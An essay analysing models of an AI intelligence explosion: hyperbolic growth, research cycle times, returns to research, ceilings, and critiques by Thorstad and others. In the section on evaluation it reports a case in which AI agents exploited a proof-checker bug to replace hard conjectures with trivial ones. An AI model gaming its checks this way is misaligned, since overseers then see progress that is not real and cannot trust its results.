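The forecast that world population would reach infinity in November 2026 shows how long an extrapolated hyperbola can work and how it can fail. In their 1960 paper, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the formula

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The table compares it with actual population or, for the earlier years, modern estimates.

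| Year | Formula (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

The formula was accurate to within about 10% for more than three centuries, including the first thirty years after its publication, but then failed completely within two decades.

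The slowdown in world population growth was visible in the growth rate more than a decade before the total fell below the hyperbolic formula's prediction. Under the formula, the annual rate has to keep rising, to 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the late 1960s and was down to about 1.8% by 1980. But population had been above the predicted total, so it didn't fall below it until about 1993.

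The economist Michael Kremer explained the long acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A larger population has more potential inventors, and better technology feeds more people, so the population grows faster. According to Ord's summary, Kremer found that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. This relationship can be written as dN/dt = kN², which produces a hyperbola.

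Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World. If more people produce more inventions, the regions that began with larger populations should have progressed further before contact resumed around 1500. The Old World did have the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This ranking is better evidence for the feedback loop than a good fit to a single curve.

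Kremer's model could also account for the end of the acceleration. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, so better technology no longer produces faster population growth. People continued to invent things, but one link in the loop had broken. A fitted curve for total population contains no information about that link until it breaks. (Even with large families, the hyperbola could not have continued to its end, because from 1999 it goes to infinity in about 28 years, roughly one human generation.)

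### What would be worth measuring

The corresponding approach in AI research is to measure each link of the feedback loop separately. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their current cycle times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

A list of cycle times would have the same weakness as any other short record. Cycles of 90, 81, 73 and 66 days could be getting 10% shorter each time, which satisfies the Zeno condition if it continues. Cycles of 90, 75, 68 and 64 days could be closing half the gap to a 60-day minimum each time, which doesn't. The fourth cycles in the two series differ by only two days. A breakdown of each cycle into design, experiments and training would be more useful, because it would show how much of the remaining time more or better researchers couldn't shorten.

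To estimate the returns to research, Chan and colleagues want data on how companies divide their spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. Existing estimates of r rely on imperfect proxies for research labour, such as the number of people who have published papers in a field. Chan and colleagues also list algorithmic efficiency among the indicators that could reveal the start of an intelligence explosion. Better data on it would be especially valuable, because progress in efficiency was the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations about whether an intelligence explosion would occur.

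The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's method for directly comparing the returns to human and AI research. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent is cheaper. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 82 successive improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

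METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimised version. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. METR could use the same method to track how fast ideas get harder to find, by estimating the cost of a 1% gain at different points in the contest. The method would be little help in measuring cycle times for leading models, since each training run in the contest takes only minutes.

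Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report standardised indicators to governments and independent auditors. They also favour public funding for outside measurement, citing *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan and four colleagues. They think existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

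Companies vary in what they publish voluntarily. Naam had to leave Anthropic largely out of his comparison because it hadn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic justified its cuts to METR's public report by saying that confidential information could help other developers move faster. Confidential reports to governments and auditors would reduce that risk, but everyone else would still have to trust the governments' and auditors' conclusions.

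## What growth should be expected if cycles cannot shrink to zero?

If cycle times have a minimum, Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases. At first, people do most of the research, and AI capability grows exponentially at its familiar rate. As AI systems take over the work, cycles get shorter and the growth rate rises, making growth super-exponential. Once cycles reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than in the first phase. Eventually the improvements run out and capability levels off.

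Suppose human researchers complete one cycle a year and each cycle doubles A. Automation then makes every cycle 20% shorter than the one before, until cycles reach a minimum of one month. The first automated cycle takes 9.6 months, the second 7.7 months, and the eleventh about one month. Together the eleven cycles take 44 months and multiply A by about 2,000. After that, A doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year, compared with twofold before automation. If A can rise only a millionfold from the start of automation, the monthly doubling lasts nine months.

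Without the one-month minimum, A would become infinite 48 months after automation began. The versions with and without the minimum are identical for the first 44 months.

### What each cycle adds

When every cycle takes the same time, the shape of the growth curve depends on how much each cycle adds. Adding a fixed amount per cycle gives linear growth, and adding a fixed percentage gives exponential growth. The table shows both for one-month cycles, along with a case in which the percentage gain keeps rising.

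| Gain from each monthly cycle | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 100 | 220 | 340 | 700 |
| 10% | 100 | 314 | 985 | 30,400 |
| 10%, then 11%, 12% and so on | 100 | 561 | 10,300 | 30 billion |

Ord finds it quite plausible that each cycle improves AI by a fixed proportion, and his fast exponential depends on this. But the standard model with r above 1 implies that the percentage gains rise, because a larger automated workforce gets more done in a month. Li and colleagues found double-exponential growth for this reason when they added a fixed delay. Ord therefore needs to explain why a million automated researchers would improve AI by only the same percentage in a month as a thousand would.

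Limits on working in parallel could restrain growth. A company that doubles its factories can make twice as many goods, but two research teams might make the same discovery, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from this difference. If researchers can divide a month's work in only so many ways, adding more of them eventually stops raising the month's gain. Ideas also get harder to find, which lowers the monthly percentage gain. Growth would be exponential, rather than faster or slower, only if that percentage stayed constant, and nothing guarantees that the effects raising and lowering it will cancel out exactly.

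### Limits on capability and limits on speed

A ceiling on capability is a level that A cannot pass. A ceiling on speed lets A keep rising but limits how fast it rises, either in units per year or in percent per year.

Each of these limits prevents a singularity, but they have very different results, even if they begin to apply at the same moment. For example, if capability A follows the hyperbola dA/dt = A², with time in years and A starting at 1, it reaches 10 after about eleven months. It is then rising at 100 units a year, which is a continuous growth rate of 1,000% a year. If 10 is the ceiling on capability, A stays there. If 100 units a year is the maximum speed, A is 110 a year later and 210 the year after. If 1,000% a year is the maximum growth rate, A is about 220,000 a year later and nearly 5 billion the year after.

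An intelligence explosion could stop at any of several very different levels of capability, and two explosions could stop at different ones. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict every chaotic system. An explosion might stop well below that level because it reaches the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or because it lacks data about some kinds of work. It might also stall earlier because of flaws in the AI system that started it. Ord warns that people often assume, without saying so, that an explosion ends only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing.

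A ceiling may have little effect until A is close to it. Ord models the slowdown by subtracting f(A)²/K from the growth rate f(A), where K is a large constant. If f(A) = A² and K is one million, growth stops when A reaches 1,000, but it is still at 99% of its unrestricted rate when A is 100 and 75% when A is 500. Early measurements of growth would therefore be almost useless for estimating the ceiling.

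### A simulation with a ceiling

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden tried to estimate how much progress would happen before such a ceiling took effect, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed, and people never pause the work to check on safety. The authors drew these inputs at random many times:

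| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace when the number of researchers doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The median r starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which adjustments like Eth and Davidson's raise to about 3. Two further adjustments lower it, first to 1.7 because some algorithms work only on ever larger collections of chips, and then to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software improves.

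The distance to the limits is even more speculative. The authors estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. If training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸, matching human learning would be a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency. They add between four and ten further orders of magnitude for improving on the brain, for example with more and better-chosen data. Even the low end of their total range is a millionfold gain, while the largest gain they cite from Epoch AI's data is about a hundredfold over three years.

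In the simulation, r falls by the same amount every time software efficiency doubles, and it reaches zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. The results are:

| AI progress at the recent pace | Happens within one year | Happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

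They count AI progress from both software and chips, and assume that each has recently contributed half. Three years of overall AI progress from software alone would therefore require six years' worth of software progress. They think AI progress could average more than ten times its recent pace over a year, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

In a typical run, with every input at its median, software progress jumps to eight times its recent pace, and feedback then raises that pace by only about another 30%. By then, software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits (measured in orders of magnitude), r has dropped to 1, and progress begins to slow rather than run away. The first year still brings about four years of AI progress, mostly because of the initial jump. In more explosive runs, r starts well above 1 and the limits are far away.

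The simulation has no minimum cycle time. At the median, the first doubling of software efficiency takes about 11 days. If a cycle took a month, each one would have to make software more than six times as efficient to match that pace. In a version that includes retraining, companies shorten training runs whenever progress speeds up. The probabilities hardly change, partly because progress slows down in many simulations, which gives companies time for longer training runs. But this version sets no minimum length for training runs, so it doesn't test the effect of one.

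Another version begins before full automation, with AI assistance increasing over five years. In this version, the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rises from about 20% to 32%. The paper attributes the increase to more favourable inputs for r and for the distance to the limits.

### How two forecasts treat delays

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the takeoff into milestones, the first of which is a "superhuman coder". Using 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 such agents for every human researcher, each completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. The superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole research job, comes later. According to Davidson and Houlden, the forecast relies mainly on estimates of how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without its help and how much AI would speed up the work.

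The forecast's milestones are at finite levels of ability, so it needs no singularity. Its estimated speed-ups allow for shortages of computing power, but some are so large that delays matter a great deal. One estimate is that superhuman researchers would make software progress 417 times as fast. At that speed, ten years of human research would take nine days, a tenth as long as a three-month training run. Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation with their own model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median in *AI 2027*.

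In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project acknowledges that until recently it had left out the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms during takeoff. The latest version of its AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training run. The project reports that this change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

The model assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and it doesn't include automated hardware research, which would speed up the slower takeoffs. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, adjusts for unknown sequential steps. In a quarter of his simulations, at least six months must pass between the automation of coding and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This minimum applies to the whole takeoff, so individual cycles can still be very short.

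The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. The group estimates that AI has so far progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is some evidence about when the takeoff might start, but little about its shape, because the scenario's fastest growth comes after coding is automated.

### Do diminishing returns defeat the argument?

Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not justified their growth assumptions. He targets a demanding version of the idea, in which accelerating growth continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers that claim so extraordinary that a few suggestive arguments cannot support it.

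One of Thorstad's objections is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because far more people and money went into the research. Thorstad adds that replacing people with machines wouldn't solve this, because the difficulty is in the problem, whoever works on it.

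He is right about that, but his chip example is weak evidence against acceleration. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort had to double only about four times, which gives an r of about 5. If every doubling in chip performance had also doubled the research workforce, the workforce would have grown much faster than the difficulty. Genewein and colleagues note that computing power adjusted for better algorithms grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. Progress in drug research did not increase the number of researchers in this way.

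Thorstad's stronger point is that past returns are weak evidence about returns in the distant future. He criticises Chalmers for relying on the example of Alan Turing, whose unusual ability produced the computer, because early success in a field doesn't show that returns will stay high after the easy discoveries are gone. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by making r fall to zero, and they still find an explosion of several years' progress more likely than not.

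Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing resources. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on leading chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, a factor of 33 million, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power produced linear gains at best.

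The weak relationship between resources and intelligence is a good reason not to treat a millionfold gain in software efficiency as a millionfold gain in intelligence. It counts less against Davidson and Houlden, because they measure progress by how many years it would take at the recent pace. They estimate that a thousandfold increase in effective computing power would bring as much progress as the last three years did, whatever that amounts to on a scale of intelligence. However, they have to assume that further increases will keep producing similar gains.

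Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck can hold back the entire process. If a program spends a tenth of its time on steps that nobody can speed up, it can become at most ten times as fast. This rules out a singularity as long as those steps take the same time in every cycle. But making AI research ten times as fast would still be an enormous change.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author reply to philosophical critics and define the singularity hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will occur once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Their definition does not mention hyperbolic growth or orders of magnitude in intelligence, so a reader can accept it and still reject Thorstad's version.

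### Evaluation, experiments and physical work

Genewein and colleagues list several obstacles that could slow AI's progress beyond human level or stop it for years. They regard the size of each obstacle as an open question.

Difficulty in evaluating AI systems could limit how capable they become. A company can improve a system only if it can tell which version is better, and people will find this hard once AI systems produce work beyond human understanding. Automatic tests have weaknesses that AI agents exploit. In one case the report describes, agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no power to stop it. A research loop that relied on such a test could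 record rapid progress while its systems got no better at research.

Experiments and physical work, such as making chips, limit the speed of AI research. Even if AI systems proposed new physical theories in seconds, chemical reactions would take as long as before.

Genewein and colleagues also discuss an "abstraction barrier". Current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. The authors doubt that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian knowledge could work out general relativity. If future systems have to discover new concepts by observing the physical world, intelligence may grow only as fast as empirical science, which they describe as a linear slowdown.

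AI systems have found previously unknown results, including faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, so training on human work doesn't confine them to human conclusions. But computers can check mathematical proofs, so success in mathematics doesn't show whether AI can form new concepts from raw observations. Software research falls somewhere in between, because its experiments run on computers but can take weeks.

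### Would a shortage of data slow an explosion or stop it?

In his September 2026 analysis for Forethought, Davidson expects two slowdowns. First, training data will be harder to improve once AI systems surpass human experts. Second, AI systems may be worse at using methods they invent than methods humans invented, which Davidson calls a "paradigm tax". Current models learn a technique from millions of examples in textbooks, tutorials and existing code, but no such material will explain the methods AI systems invent.

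Davidson argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each would make every step harder by about the same factor. Suppose successive steps would take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, for a total of 24 months. If data problems make every step take 50% longer, each step still takes half as long as the one before, and the total becomes 36 months. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

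Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, expects a longer delay. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that much of the knowledge needed for AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has done. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, AI developers would need months of recordings, and their first attempt to use them would fail. Such delays could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

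The two arguments involve different kinds of delay. If gathering data added a fixed three months to every step in the example, the first ten steps would take 54 months and each later one about three months, so there would be no singularity. Davidson's argument works only if the time needed to gather data also shrinks as AI improves.

For research on software, he has a good case that it could. AI companies can watch their own research, see where their systems fail and create exercises for those tasks. He also argues that a learning method can work in fields it wasn't designed for, as when the same method mastered both chess and Go. Reed's objection is stronger for chip factories and other physical work, where the company has to collect data from outside. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training exercises for AI developers, told Transformer that expert knowledge already severely limits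 that work. Both sides broadly agree that AI will overcome these problems and disagree mainly about how long it will take.

Davidson accepts that a related problem could prevent an explosion. If many algorithmic advances work only when training runs keep growing, progress on a fixed stock of chips might be half as fast, which would halve r. He classifies this as a shortage of computing power, not data. His simulation with Houlden already includes a cut of almost that size, from 3 to 1.7, so halving their median r of 1.2 would count much of the effect twice.

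### How fast a finite curve can be

AI progress can become much faster without any change in the shape of its curve. Ord considers a case where human research alone would have produced the curve A(t), and AI speeds it up to A(10t). An exponential curve would stay exponential, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. GPT-3.5 came three years after GPT-2, and the reasoning model o3 came three years after GPT-3.5. At ten times that pace, each advance would take less than four months. Ord thinks this speedup alone could create many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, since safety research and public institutions might not speed up as much.

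The difference between a singular curve and a finite one also depends on how far growth can go. The table shows how long A takes to reach various limits after automation starts, using the earlier example in which each cycle doubles A and takes 20% less time than the last.

| Limit on growth in A | Cycles keep shrinking | No cycle under one month | Human research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 43 months | 43 months | 10 years |
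| A millionfold | 47 months | 53 months | 20 years |
| A trillionfold | 48 months | 73 months | 40 years |

If growth is limited to a thousandfold, it ends before cycles reach their minimum length, so the minimum has no effect. With a millionfold limit, the minimum adds less than six months. With a trillionfold limit, it adds about two years, but automation still compresses 40 years of progress into about six.
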